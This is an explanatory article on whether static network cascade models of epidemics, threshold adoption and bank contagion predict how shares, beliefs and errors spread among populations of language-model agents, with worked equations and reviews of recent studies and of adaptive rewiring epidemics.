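# Do static network cascade models apply to populations of adaptive agents?

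## What do static cascade models assume, and what do adaptive agents do differently?

In a cascade, a change in one member of a group causes the same change in others, which pass it on in turn. Diseases, bank failures, power cuts, rumours and fashions all spread this way. Mathematicians have modelled such processes since Daniel Bernoulli's work on epidemics in 1760. In recent decades, many have used networks, which record who is in contact with whom.

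A static cascade model assumes that the connections in a network never change and that every member reacts by a fixed rule. These assumptions often let a researcher work out on paper whether a small disturbance will die out or spread through the whole system. But people avoid the sick, and banks stop lending to a rival in trouble, so their connections change. The assumptions may also fail for AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) decides what to do next, sends messages and uses tools with little supervision. Large numbers of these agents already interact, and static models are the most developed tools for studying how an error or a false belief would spread among them.

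### Epidemics and the critical point

A network consists of nodes, which represent its members, and links, which represent the connections between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. In some networks most nodes have a degree close to the average, while in others a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links and the rest have few.

The oldest of the classic models describes an infection. Each node is either susceptible or infected. An infected node passes the infection along each of its links at a rate β and recovers at a rate μ, after which it becomes susceptible again or stays immune, depending on the disease. It remains infectious for 1/μ days on average and infects β others per link per day, so if every node has k links, one case infects k × β/μ others on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R.

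Suppose an infection passes along a link at a rate of 0.05 a day and lasts five days on average. Each link then produces an average of 0.25 new cases. If everyone has three contacts, R is 0.75 and each round of infection is smaller than the last. If everyone has six, R is 1.5 and the outbreak grows exponentially. With four contacts, R equals 1, the critical point at which small local outbreaks give way to system-wide ones. In their review *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014) compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

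The formula uses mean-field theory, which replaces each node's particular neighbours with an average neighbour, so it does not account for, for instance, the fact that whoever infected a node is already one of that node's contacts. An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but does not guarantee it, because the first few cases may all recover before they infect anyone.

### Thresholds and the cascade window

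In an infection, each contact acts independently, but people making decisions usually consider their contacts together. Someone choosing whether to join a protest or adopt a new technology looks at what others are doing, and one enthusiast among ten friends may have little influence. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, models this with a threshold rule. Each node has a threshold φ between 0 and 1, and it switches permanently from "off" to "on" once at least that fraction of its neighbours is on.

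When a cascade starts from a single node in a large, sparse network, hardly any node has two active neighbours in the early stages, so the cascade can grow only through nodes that one active neighbour can activate. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable. A node with k neighbours is vulnerable if its threshold φ is at most 1/k. With a threshold of 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because 1/5 is 0.20, but a node with six is not because 1/6 is about 0.17.

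A large cascade then requires vulnerable nodes to be connected to one another across the network. To find out when they are, follow a random link to the node at its end. Nodes with many links are easier to reach this way, so the chance of arriving at a node of degree k is k × pₖ/z, where pₖ is the share of nodes with that degree and z is the average degree. The node is vulnerable with probability ρₖ, and if it is, the cascade can leave it by its other k − 1 links. Adding up over all degrees gives the number of onward links that each link opens:

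(1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ

System-wide cascades are possible when each affected link leads, on average, to more than one further affected link, and cascades die out when that average is below 1. The average is equivalent to a reproduction number, with links in place of infected people.

More contacts always help an infection spread. Extra links in a threshold model also give a cascade more routes, but they make each node harder to tip, because a single neighbour is a smaller fraction of the node's neighbours. Large cascades are therefore possible only between two critical values of the average degree, a range called the "cascade window". At a threshold of 0.18, the window runs from an average degree of about 1 to about 6.

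At the lower edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones progressively rarer. At the upper edge, almost all shocks have little effect, but a rare one spreads through the whole system. In one set of 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 6.14, Watts saw a single system-wide cascade, which reached every node. The shock that started it looked no different beforehand from the other 999.

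### A bank default, worked through

The last of the classic models applies the same idea to banks that lend to each other. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, describe each bank by its balance sheet. A bank's assets include loans to other banks, and its equity is its assets minus its debts. Losses come out of equity first, and a bank whose losses exceed its equity is insolvent.

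For example, a bank might have assets of 100 and equity of 4, and have lent 20 in equal parts to k other banks. If one borrower defaults and repays nothing, the bank loses 20/k, which is more than its equity only if k is below 5. With four borrowers it loses 5 and fails, while with ten it loses 2 and survives with half its equity. With exactly five it loses all its equity but can still just cover its debts.

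Suppose m of the k borrowers default at once. The bank loses m × 20/k, and it fails if m/k is more than 4/20, or 0.2. This is the Watts threshold rule, in which a node changes state when the fraction of its neighbours that have done so reaches a threshold. The bank's threshold is its equity divided by its lending to other banks. The rules differ only at exact equality, where a node in the Watts model changes state but the bank survives. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, observes that many models of financial contagion are variations on this threshold rule.

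Here too, crises are likely only within a window of average degree. Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks with these balance sheets, linked them at random, destroyed all the outside assets of one bank, and counted a crisis whenever more than 5% of the system defaulted. They repeated this 1,000 times for each average degree. With an average of three to four borrowers per bank, about 80% of the shocks led to a crisis. Above an average of eight, no more than five shocks in 1,000 did, but every bank failed in each of those crises. They call this tendency "robust-yet-fragile". *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), the version of the paper that the Bank of England published two years later, argues that nobody should have taken the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 as a reliable guide to its future.

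### Where adaptive agents depart from these models

All three models make the simplifying assumptions that links and responses are fixed and that failure spreads only along the links the modeller has drawn.

**Fixed links.** Pastor-Satorras and colleagues accept a static network as a good approximation when the spread is much faster than any change in the links. Gai and Kapadia defend their static network of banks on this ground. They argue that in normal times banks are so safe that small changes in risk do not affect who lends to whom, and that in a crisis contagion moves too fast for anyone to react. This argument is reasonable for interbank loans but much weaker for an agent that can stop answering a contact as quickly as the contact can send it something harmful.

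A network is adaptive when its links respond to the states of its nodes and those states respond to the links. *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (Berner, Gross and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a network whose links change over time independently of the nodes' states. Only an adaptive network has feedback between links and states, so a cascade changes the links along which it spreads. One such change is rewiring, in which a node drops a link to one node and forms a link to another. Some links may change before the cascade begins. *The Physics of Financial Networks* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2021) notes that financial actors change their links partly because they are trying to anticipate what the network will become.

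Language-model agents choose partners when allowed to. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave 50 agents three messaging platforms and no goal, and let each decide whether to talk and to whom. The agents contacted one another widely in the first hours, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), one agent proposed a connection and the other accepted or declined it, and the resulting network had a few highly connected hubs. These results show that a cascade may spread on a different network from the one a modeller starts with, but neither shows agents dropping a partner because that partner has failed, which is the behaviour that would matter most in a cascade.

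Static cascade models assume fixed responses. In the Watts model, each node receives a threshold once and keeps it. The banks are simpler still, because they don't choose whether to default. A node that absorbs losses by a fixed rule and does nothing to avoid them is called a passive node. The general term for such a rule is the response function, which gives the probability that an agent adopts a state, given what its neighbours have done.

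Researchers can measure this function directly in a language model by asking it the same question many times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told an agent that some number of the accounts it follows had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. If only the fraction mattered, agents would respond the same way to 2 accounts out of 10 as to 20 out of 100. In fact, the agents shared with a probability of at most 0.01 in the first case and between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. When one of three contacts had shared, the probability was 0.82 for a post on gun rights and at most 0.23 for the other three posts.

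An agent whose answer depends on the post and on its number of contacts follows a more complicated rule than the one in the Watts model, but that rule may still be fixed. Baumann and Starnini kept it fixed by giving their agents no memory of earlier decisions. Memory would let the rule change. When Alisch and colleagues replaced one agent's accumulated memories with another's, the recipient's behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. An agent that has been through one cascade might therefore respond differently to the next, and a response function measured beforehand would then be out of date.

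**Failure only along the modelled links.** Two banks with no dealings can still cause each other to fail if they hold the same assets, because a hurried sale by one can lower the price for both. Caccioli calls this indirect contagion. Gai and Kapadia added a version of it to their own model, in which the price falls by 10% when banks in default have sold a tenth of the system's illiquid assets. The bank in the example above holds 80 in such assets, so a 5% fall in their price costs it 4, which is all its equity. On this price rule, selling roughly a twentieth of the system's illiquid assets is enough to wipe out every bank's equity, whoever its borrowers are.

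For AI agents, the shared asset that creates common exposure may be a model, a tool or a source of data. In each of Baumann and Starnini's networks, all 1,000 agents ran on the same language model. The 50 agents that Alisch and colleagues studied reached their language models through a single piece of routing software, so a fault in it could have silenced agents with no ties to each other as well as close partners.

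A modeller could represent a shared fault as an ordinary cascade with a large start, but the cascade condition assumes a small start, in which almost no node has more than one failed neighbour. That assumption no longer holds if the fault takes out a third of all agents at once. For example, a bank might survive the default of any one of its ten borrowers but fail when three default together.

### Three senses of transfer

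A static cascade model applied to a population of adaptive agents can succeed or fail in three separate respects.

The qualitative phenomena of static cascade models may carry over to adaptive agents: there is a critical point, tiny shocks occasionally have very large effects, and a long quiet spell is poor evidence of safety. Watts set out to explain why large cascades are rare and why the shocks that trigger them look like any others, and found that his explanation held for random networks with any distribution of thresholds and degrees. When Gai and Kapadia let creditors recover part of their money from a failed bank, contagion became less likely but the general picture did not change. These results are encouraging signs of robustness, but they come only from static models.

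The **location of the critical point** is a harder test, because the changes that leave the phenomena intact do move it. In the Watts model, giving nodes unequal thresholds widens the cascade window, while adding hubs makes the network less vulnerable to random shocks. Among the banks, uneven lending also widens the window. If equity is 5% of assets instead of 4%, a single default brings down only banks with fewer than four borrowers, and at 3% it brings down banks with as many as six. A regulator setting a minimum number of borrowers would therefore need to locate the critical point accurately.

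Static models also predict **cascade size**, and they can get it wrong while getting the critical point right, or the reverse. Within the cascade window, the frequency of large cascades depends on how many nodes belong to the connected cluster of vulnerable nodes or are adjacent to it, while their size depends on how much of the whole network is connected. If agents ignore small outbreaks but cut their links once a tenth of the population has failed, they act too late to change the conditions under which a cascade takes off. A static model could then get the critical point right and still greatly overstate the damage. Conversely, nearly every node fails far inside the window, so a forecast of near-total collapse may come true even if the model badly misplaces the window's edge. Baumann and Starnini accordingly report two quantities for each post, the smallest starting share of sharers from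 which it reaches half of the agents and the share of agents that have passed it on when the cascade stops.

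## Can a static model predict cascades among language-model agents when the links are fixed?

If agents keep the same links throughout a cascade, the only other thing a static model has to get right is the response function. This is unusually easy to obtain for language-model agents, because researchers can ask them how they would react to two, five or nine friends doing the same thing. Researchers can rarely observe this in people. The language model also runs unchanged inside the population, so researchers don't have to worry that their subjects will act differently outside the laboratory.

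De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used this approach on groups in which every agent sees every other. They showed one agent at a time which of two arbitrary options each of the others had chosen, and recorded how often it picked each option. For nearly every language model they tried, the probability followed an S-shaped curve with one parameter, the "majority force", which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. This force usually weakened as the group grew. Llama 3 70B agents could not reliably agree in groups larger than about 30, and GPT-4o agents could not in groups larger than about 80. So even in this simple setting, a response measured at one group size did not hold at another.

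### Measuring one agent's response

Baumann and Starnini applied the method to networks, where agents see only their own contacts. They built three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. Two are random networks with average degrees of 2 and 5. The third has an average degree of about 6 and contains hubs. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, but the best connected has up to 155.

In each run, a fraction of the agents, chosen at random, starts by sharing one of four political posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. An agent that has not shared the post receives a prompt each time another of its contacts shares it. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, includes the post and the number of followed peers who support it (m of k), and requests a yes or a no. Agents cannot undo a share, and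 the cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. All the agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and Baumann and Starnini averaged 100 cascades for each starting fraction.

A separate experiment measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post in a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared it. The model received the same prompt 200 times for every combination of m and k, across 147 values of k, which took about two million queries per post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once roughly 30% of them, or about 6, had shared. An agent with 152 contacts reached that point at only 8% to 12%, or 12 to 18 contacts. The threshold is therefore neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of contacts.

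### From one decision to a whole cascade

An agent can face the question several times, because each new sharer among its contacts prompts it again. To have held out until m contacts have shared, it must have said no m times. Its probability of having shared by then is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent with three contacts says yes with probability 0.2 when one has shared and 0.5 when two have. It refuses both times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability that it has said yes by the time two contacts have shared, F(2, 3), is 0.6. Baumann and Starnini call F the effective response. F never falls as more contacts share, even where f, the probability of saying yes at each step, does. It also does not depend on the order in which the contacts shared.

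This agent behaves exactly as if it drew a hidden threshold once, at the start, from a distribution that F determines, and shared as soon as that many contacts had shared. So these language-model agents form a threshold model of the kind Watts studied, except that the distribution of thresholds depends on an agent's degree.

The next step uses mean-field theory. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing, and let s be the share of agents that start the cascade. The agent at the end of the link either started the cascade or was persuaded by its other contacts, so

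q = s + (1 − s) × Σ (k pₖ/z) × A(k, q)

Here k pₖ/z is again the chance that a link leads to an agent of degree k, and A(k, q) is the chance that the other k − 1 contacts persuade that agent. For example, if an agent has three contacts and q is 0.1, exactly one of its other two contacts shares with probability 0.18, and both share with probability 0.01. With F(1, 3) at 0.2 and F(2, 3) at 0.6, A(3, 0.1) is 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.04.

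Because q appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by iteration. At q = 0, the right-hand side equals s. Putting s back in gives a slightly higher value, and so on until the value stops changing. The final cascade size then follows from a similar sum over all k contacts of each agent. When s is small, the iteration may stop at a low value of q, which corresponds to a cascade that stays local. A larger s raises the whole right-hand side, and at some point the low solution disappears and q rises to a high one. The value of s at which this happens is the tipping point, the smallest starting share that takes a post to half of the agents.

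The theory predicted the tipping points well. On the denser random network, it predicted a range from 0.058 for the post that tipped most easily to 0.211 for the one that tipped least easily, and the observed range in the language-model populations was 0.059 to 0.206. On the network with hubs, the predicted range was 0.044 to 0.133 and the observed range was 0.056 to 0.147. Baumann and Starnini attribute most deviations near the tipping points to the limited size of the networks, which makes gradual a jump that would be sharp in an infinite network.

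The theory also explained why only the gun-rights post produced a sudden system-wide cascade on the sparse random network. The value in the Watts condition, computed with F(1, k) as the chance that one sharer is enough to make an agent share, is 0.79 for this post and at most 0.33 for the others. All are below 1, so a single sharer would not start a large cascade. But 0.79 is close enough to 1 that about 16 starting agents in 1,000 carried the gun-rights post to 73% of the network.

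The police post, and to a lesser extent the milder migration post, spread slightly earlier among the agents than their measured responses predicted. The prompts were identical in the measurement and in the population, so any gap should be sampling noise. Each value of f has a standard error of up to 0.035, and a cascade can magnify such errors, which may explain the earlier spread.

### When the measurement leaves out degree

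Most earlier work used one curve for everyone, which takes far less work than measuring f at 147 degrees. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025), a study of human participants, recorded their decisions with four neighbours and assumed that the same fractions would apply at any other degree. Baumann and Starnini say that Passaro and colleagues (2026) likewise applied responses measured in well-mixed groups to networks, assuming that an agent's position does not affect its response.

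To test the shortcut, Baumann and Starnini averaged their own curves over all the degrees in a network, so that the response depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared, and predicted the same cascades again. On the network with hubs, the predicted final size was off by an average of 17% to 38% of the population, depending on the post. The average counts each degree once, however few agents have it, so agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of that network but contribute 94% of the weight. The average agent therefore responds almost like a hub, and the model predicts that a post will sweep the network from a starting share of 1% or less, compared with 4% to 13% with the full response.

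A better average response only partly improves the predictions. When Baumann and Starnini weighted each degree by how often a cascade reaches it, the mean error across all twelve combinations of post and network fell from 0.140 to 0.076, but the error rose in three combinations. Predictions were even worse when they gave every agent the response curve measured in one large group, with a degree of 155. The model then predicted that every post would take over every network, even from the smallest starting share they tried, if the curve was applied to the fraction of neighbors sharing, and that almost nothing would spread if it was applied to the number sharing.

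A modeller also cannot correct the degree-blind prediction by multiplying it by a known factor, because the error varies in both sign and size. On the sparse network, the average response to one sharer among three contacts was 0.45 for the gun-rights post, but the measured response was 0.82, so the degree-blind model missed a cascade that did happen. In most other cases it predicted cascades too early. Baumann and Starnini summarised in one number how far each post's response departs from a pure fraction rule, and all four posts scored between 0.13 and 0.15. Yet on the same networks, the error relative to that number typically differed between posts by a factor of about two. The error depends on whether the degree-blind response is wrong at the values of m and k that the cascade passes through.

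Unequal degrees increase the error. When every agent has seven contacts, the average degree is exact and the error is zero. As Baumann and Starnini moved links from poorly connected agents to well-connected ones, keeping the average at seven, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.30.

The error also grows near the tipping point, for a reason that applies to any cascade model. Suppose a slight mistake in the response adds one sharing link to the prediction. That link leads to r further sharing links on average, those lead to r² more, and so on, so the total effect is

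1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, far from the tipping point, the mistake doubles. It grows tenfold at 0.9 and fiftyfold at 0.98, and at the tipping point, where r reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Beyond that point the formula no longer applies, because one model predicts a local cascade and the other a global one. So a static model with a slightly wrong response can accurately predict cascades that are clearly small or clearly large, but still fail to predict whether a borderline one will spread.

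### Beliefs that agents can give up

Sharing a post is irreversible in these experiments, but an agent can abandon a belief. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how agents both adopt and abandon beliefs in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They used claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model cannot know from its training, and they could make a claim less plausible by raising the temperature it gave. Each agent read how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and answered whether it would adopt it.

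The probability that an agent adopted a claim followed an S-shaped curve, so a few believers had little effect, but a few more made adoption likely. The number needed depended on the claim, the source and the agent's assigned character. A plausible claim needed about three endorsing peers if they were professional meteorologists and more than nine if they were known for spreading rumours. Agents told to be sceptical never adopted any claim, while credulous ones accepted most claims from a single peer.

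Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on fixed networks. As the claim became less plausible, the population switched from nearly full adoption to very little. Around the switch, identical conditions produced widespread belief in some runs and hardly any in others. This is a sign of bistability, in which the same parameters allow two stable outcomes and the starting state or early chance decides between them. Static threshold models show the same behaviour.

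To test whether a consensus would dissolve, they added agents that never abandon the claim, raising their share from zero to 40% and then lowering it back to zero. The population adopted an implausible claim only after many such agents were added, and it kept the claim after all of them were removed. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the condition that starts a spread differs from the one that ends it. The gap between the results as the share rose and as it fell was nearly four times as large for a forecast of 45°C as for 22°C.

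Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a consensus does not fade by itself, at least among 30 agents running on one of two small models, with 15 runs at each level of plausibility. They withdrew the pressure that had created the belief, but no agent argued the other side or brought contrary evidence. Their test therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that consensus is far harder to remove than to establish.

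They also converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so an agent with three contacts and one with fifteen received the same prompt if their shares were equal. This assumes that only the share matters, not the number of contacts. That assumption failed for Baumann and Starnini, although it matters less among 30 agents than among 1,000. In networks of equal degree, belief reached 67% of the agents where neighbours were often linked to one another and 43% where they mostly were not. The mean-field equation above assumes that an agent's contacts have no links among themselves, so it would not predict this difference. Cascade theories for clustered networks exist, but none of these studies has combined one with a measured response.

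### Transmission coefficients from very small groups

A single number for each link, like β/μ in the epidemic model, is a cruder alternative to a full response function. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) estimated such numbers for preferences about how to answer a question. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek's chat model, could answer tasks in five styles, such as step by step or by analogy. One agent compared pairs of another's answers for 20 rounds, and a fixed rule raised the winning style's weight by 8% and cut the losing style's by 4%. Liu's coefficient is the distance the weights had moved by the end, relative to their original size. The six coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The paper gives the number of repeat runs as two in the text and four in the table.

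These numbers are probably weak evidence about contagion. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the weights still drifted. The average drift was 0.134 with coin flips and 0.202 with real judges in one comparison, and 0.169 and 0.149 in another. Neither difference was statistically significant, so much of the coefficient may be random drift from the update rule.

Liu arranges the coefficients in a matrix and predicts a cascade when its largest eigenvalue, the counterpart of a reproduction number, is above 1. But each agent's influence on itself is set to 1, so any positive influence between agents raises the eigenvalue above 1, and the coin-flip matrix also meets the criterion. Liu concedes that the criterion is "nearly tautological". Without the self-influence, the eigenvalue is 0.39, well below the critical point for an epidemic.

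Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) obtained much cleaner numbers in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, but the reason they are cleaner also limits what they mean. Six agents running on grok-4.3 answered 36 fictional two-option questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One agent began with a false answer, which its contacts saw with a stated reliability of 0.80. One third of the exposed contacts adopted the false answer whether each agent had two, four or five contacts, so the average number of immediate converts was exactly one third of the degree (0.667, 1.333 and 1.667). This matches the formula R = k × β/μ, with one third as the transmission per link.

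The one third, however, results from the reliabilities the experimenters chose. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80, and in all 420 decisions the model went with the higher number, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Niu and colleagues say that this tests instruction-following and does not estimate how errors spread spontaneously. The 12 questions they followed to the end also show that a reproduction number can be a poor guide to spread in a small group. A value of 1.667 would mean exponential growth in a large population, but here each agent had five contacts, so the starting agent reached everyone at once, a third of them accepted the error, and the cascade stopped because nobody was left to ask.

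In their theory, extra links raise R if each message keeps its full influence however many an agent sends. But if an agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its contacts, R is the same for every network in which each agent has at least one contact to send to, because each new link weakens the others. A static model of AI agents therefore has to specify how influence scales with the number of contacts before we can use it to predict whether a denser network is more dangerous.

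### What the agreement proves

The best evidence for transfer remains the match between the measured response and the 1,000-agent cascades, and Baumann and Starnini describe that match as expected. The experiment imposed the static model's assumptions, so each decision depended only on the post, m and k, with no memory or changing links. Under those conditions, replacing the language model with a weighted coin that has the same odds can change the result only by chance.

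The mean-field equation could still have failed on networks of this size, but it did not. The failure of the degree-blind predictions is more informative, because it shows that a static model with the right form can still give badly wrong answers in a population that satisfies every other assumption.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that their result rests on one language model, one prompt and four posts, and that they have not tested whether rewording the gun-rights post would change its unusual response. Their networks are also synthetic, while real ones are rarely known in full. A response measured for one network carries over to another only if it covers the degrees found there, and the work needed to cover them grows with the square of the largest degree. Agents in actual use also have personalities, memories and access to the arguments their contacts make. The formula for F fails when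 agents have memory, because successive refusals are no longer independent and their probabilities cannot be multiplied.

They reply that researchers can measure any further variable in the same way. Researchers would start with a single f, then use one for each persona, then one for each possible history, and stop when the prediction matches the population. The description of the agent they stop at is the simplest one that still predicts the group.

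*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) replaced language-model agents with a table of the model's choice probabilities for each possible memory. The agents meet in random pairs, each picks one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. A meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one and the partly filled ones. Populations simulated from the table closely reproduced direct runs of the language model. Above a critical group size, a mean-field equation over the same table also predicted which word the population would settle on. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

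Memory was essential to the prediction. Agents on four different models started with almost the same leaning between "her" and "his", but populations on two of the models settled on "her" and populations on the other two settled on "his". The first choice alone would not have predicted this difference.

An agent with a short memory is thus still a static node whose fixed rule covers a longer list of situations. But if the agent remembered ten meetings instead of five, the list would grow to about 1.4 million entries, even with only two words and no network. An agent that keeps free-form notes has no finite list of situations to work through.

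The alternative is to fit a simple formula to observed behaviour and accept some error. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) fits such a formula to groups of 32 agents with distinct personas, which exchanged written messages for eight rounds over fixed friendly and unfriendly links. The formula predicts an agent's next opinion from its friendly neighbours' opinions, its unfriendly neighbours' opinions, and a term for its persona and the question. The scoring gives changes of opinion the same total weight as the far more common cases of no change, so a forecast that nobody changes sides scores 50% from one round to the next.

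On that measure, the formula got 75% to 86% of next-round opinions right. When it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%, which is 4 to 13 points better than assuming that no agent changes sides. It also worked on kinds of network it had not been fitted to, and in a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Part of the remaining error cannot be removed, because groups with the same personas, question and network often ended in different states. For agents that talk and have personalities, a static model can predict how often each kind of outcome occurs across many groups more reliably than it can predict the outcome of one group. The formula's average error on these frequencies was 3 to 5 percentage points per outcome.

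The links are harder to treat as one more variable. Baumann and Starnini list networks that change along with their agents' behaviour as a possible extension of their method. But f(m, k) gives only the chance that an agent with k contacts shares, not the chance that it drops a contact who has shared. Dropping that contact changes both m and k for the agent, as well as the contact's own degree. The mean-field equation takes the share of agents at each degree as given from the start, so it can't represent a cascade that alters those shares as it spreads.

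## What happens to an epidemic when nodes cut their links to the infected?

The simplest model of a cascade that changes its own network is an epidemic in which healthy nodes avoid infected ones. In *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (2006), Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius took the standard model in which nodes recover and can then be reinfected, and added a rule that lets a healthy node replace an infected contact with a healthy one. When links are fixed, the epidemic has a single critical infection rate, above which the number of infected nodes grows smoothly from zero. Rewiring makes an epidemic far harder to start. But the epidemic can also begin and end with sudden jumps, and it ends only when the infection rate falls well below the rate at which it began.

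### Three rules and three equations

An infected node infects each healthy neighbor at a rate p and recovers at a rate r (the β and μ of the epidemic model described earlier). A healthy node cuts each of its links to infected nodes at a rate w and replaces it with a link to a randomly chosen healthy node, so the total number of links stays the same.

Rewiring does not change anyone's health, so an equation that tracks only the number of infected nodes would leave it out, as Do and Gross (2010), in *Contact processes and moment closure on adaptive networks*, explain. The model has to count links too. An SS link joins two healthy (susceptible) nodes, an II link joins two infected nodes, and an SI link joins one of each. If i is the infected share of the population, s = 1 − i is the healthy share, and SS, SI and II are the numbers of links of each type divided by the number of nodes, then the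 changes per unit of time are

change in i = p × SI − r × i

change in II = p × SI × (1 + SI/s) − 2r × II

change in SS = (r + w) × SI − 2p × SI × SS/s

The first equation adds new infections, which happen only across SI links, and subtracts recoveries. In the second, each infection turns the link it travelled along into an II link, as well as the newly infected node's links to its other infected contacts, which number SI/s on average. The factor of 2 is there because an II link is lost when either end recovers. In the third, an SI link becomes an SS link when the infected end recovers or the healthy end rewires. An SS link is lost when one end catches the infection from another contact, and a healthy node has 2 × SS/s healthy contacts on average. No equation is needed for SI because the three link counts always add up to ⟨k⟩/2, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree.

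The terms SI/s and 2 × SS/s rely on the pair approximation. A node that has just caught the infection had at least one infected contact, so it may be unlike the average healthy node. The approximation assumes that having this contact doesn't change the chance that the node's other contacts are infected. It is more detailed than the mean-field approach, which assumes that healthy and infected nodes link at random and so misses the separation that rewiring creates. The pair approximation works less well where a node's contacts are also linked to one another, since one of them may have infected the rest.

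### The threshold for a new epidemic

Suppose a single node becomes infected in a healthy network. It has about ⟨k⟩ links, and each of them can carry the infection until the node recovers or the healthy contact rewires. One or the other happens at a combined rate of r + w, so a link lasts for 1/(r + w) on average and transmits the infection about p/(r + w) times. The reproduction number is therefore roughly

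R = p⟨k⟩/(r + w)

and a new epidemic can grow only if p is above (r + w)/⟨k⟩, the invasion threshold. If w is zero, this is the critical point of the static model, r/⟨k⟩. Like the static formula, this count is rough, but Hébert-Dufresne, Simon and Kiss (2026), in *Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models*, derive exactly the same threshold from the link equations.

For example, suppose the average illness lasts one unit of time (r = 1) and the average degree is 20. With fixed links, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. If w = 100, a healthy node drops an infected contact after about a hundredth of the length of an average illness, and the threshold is 101/20, or 5.05. A static model with the right network, infection rate and recovery rate would put the threshold about a hundred times too low.

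Gross and colleagues give a slightly different formula,

p* = w / (⟨k⟩ × (1 − e^(−w/r)))

which yields 5.00 in this example. It treats every illness as lasting exactly 1/r, although illnesses in the model vary at random around that average. The two formulas agree when rewiring is very slow or very fast, and differ by at most about 30%, when w is a little under twice r.

Dou (2023), in *Simulation Algorithms for Markovian and Non-Markovian Epidemics*, simulated this example with 10,000 nodes, 1% of them initially infected. The epidemic took hold at infection rates of about 4.6 and above. This threshold may be lower than 5.05 because the simulations began with 100 infected nodes instead of one, and because Dou counted a rate as high enough if the epidemic survived in at least a tenth of the runs.

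### Why an established epidemic is harder to end

When a healthy node cuts a link to an infected node, it links to another healthy node instead, so healthy nodes become better connected the longer they stay healthy. To see how far this can go, Gross and colleagues first consider rewiring without infection or recovery. The network splits into a healthy part and an infected part with no links between them. The average healthy node ends up with (1 + i)⟨k⟩ links and the average infected node with i⟨k⟩, where i is the fraction of nodes infected and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node. If ⟨k⟩ is 20, healthy nodes end up with an average of 20.2 links when 1% of nodes are infected and 30 when half are.

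When infection and recovery continue during rewiring, healthy and infected nodes don't separate completely. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, a million links and a rewiring rate w 150 times the recovery rate r, about 2% of links joined a healthy node to an infected one. At w = 300r, the variance of healthy nodes' degrees was about 100 times as large as without rewiring, because some had become hubs and others were temporarily isolated. A single infection can spread quickly through such a group.

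Rewiring therefore has two opposing effects, and the balance between them depends on how many nodes are infected. When few are infected, the rewired links are spread thinly over a large healthy population. When many are, the links concentrate on the few remaining healthy nodes, which soon become infected again. Do and Gross attribute this to an asymmetry in the rewiring rule, which always moves links towards healthy nodes. This makes a small infected group easy to isolate but leaves a small healthy group dangerously well connected.

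The result of Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues can be used to calculate how many further cases each case causes on average. At the invasion threshold, this number is exactly one while the infection is very rare. In the example with w = 100, it rises to about 1.27 by the time 1% of nodes are infected, so the epidemic speeds up. With fixed links, it falls slightly, to about 0.99, because some contacts are already infected. This difference is why the static epidemic grows smoothly from its critical point and the adaptive one jumps.

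An established epidemic can therefore survive at infection rates too low to start a new one. Dou found the lowest such rate, the persistence threshold, by starting from a network that an epidemic had already rewired and lowering the infection rate. The persistence threshold was about 1.52, compared with an invasion threshold of 4.6. The table combines these thresholds with the steady states of the three equations.

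| Infection rate p | Fixed links | Rewiring, few cases at the start | Rewiring, epidemic already established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | dies out | dies out | dies out |
| 1 | 95% infected | dies out | dies out |
| 3 | 98% infected | dies out | 98% infected |
| 6 | 99% infected | 99% infected | 99% infected |

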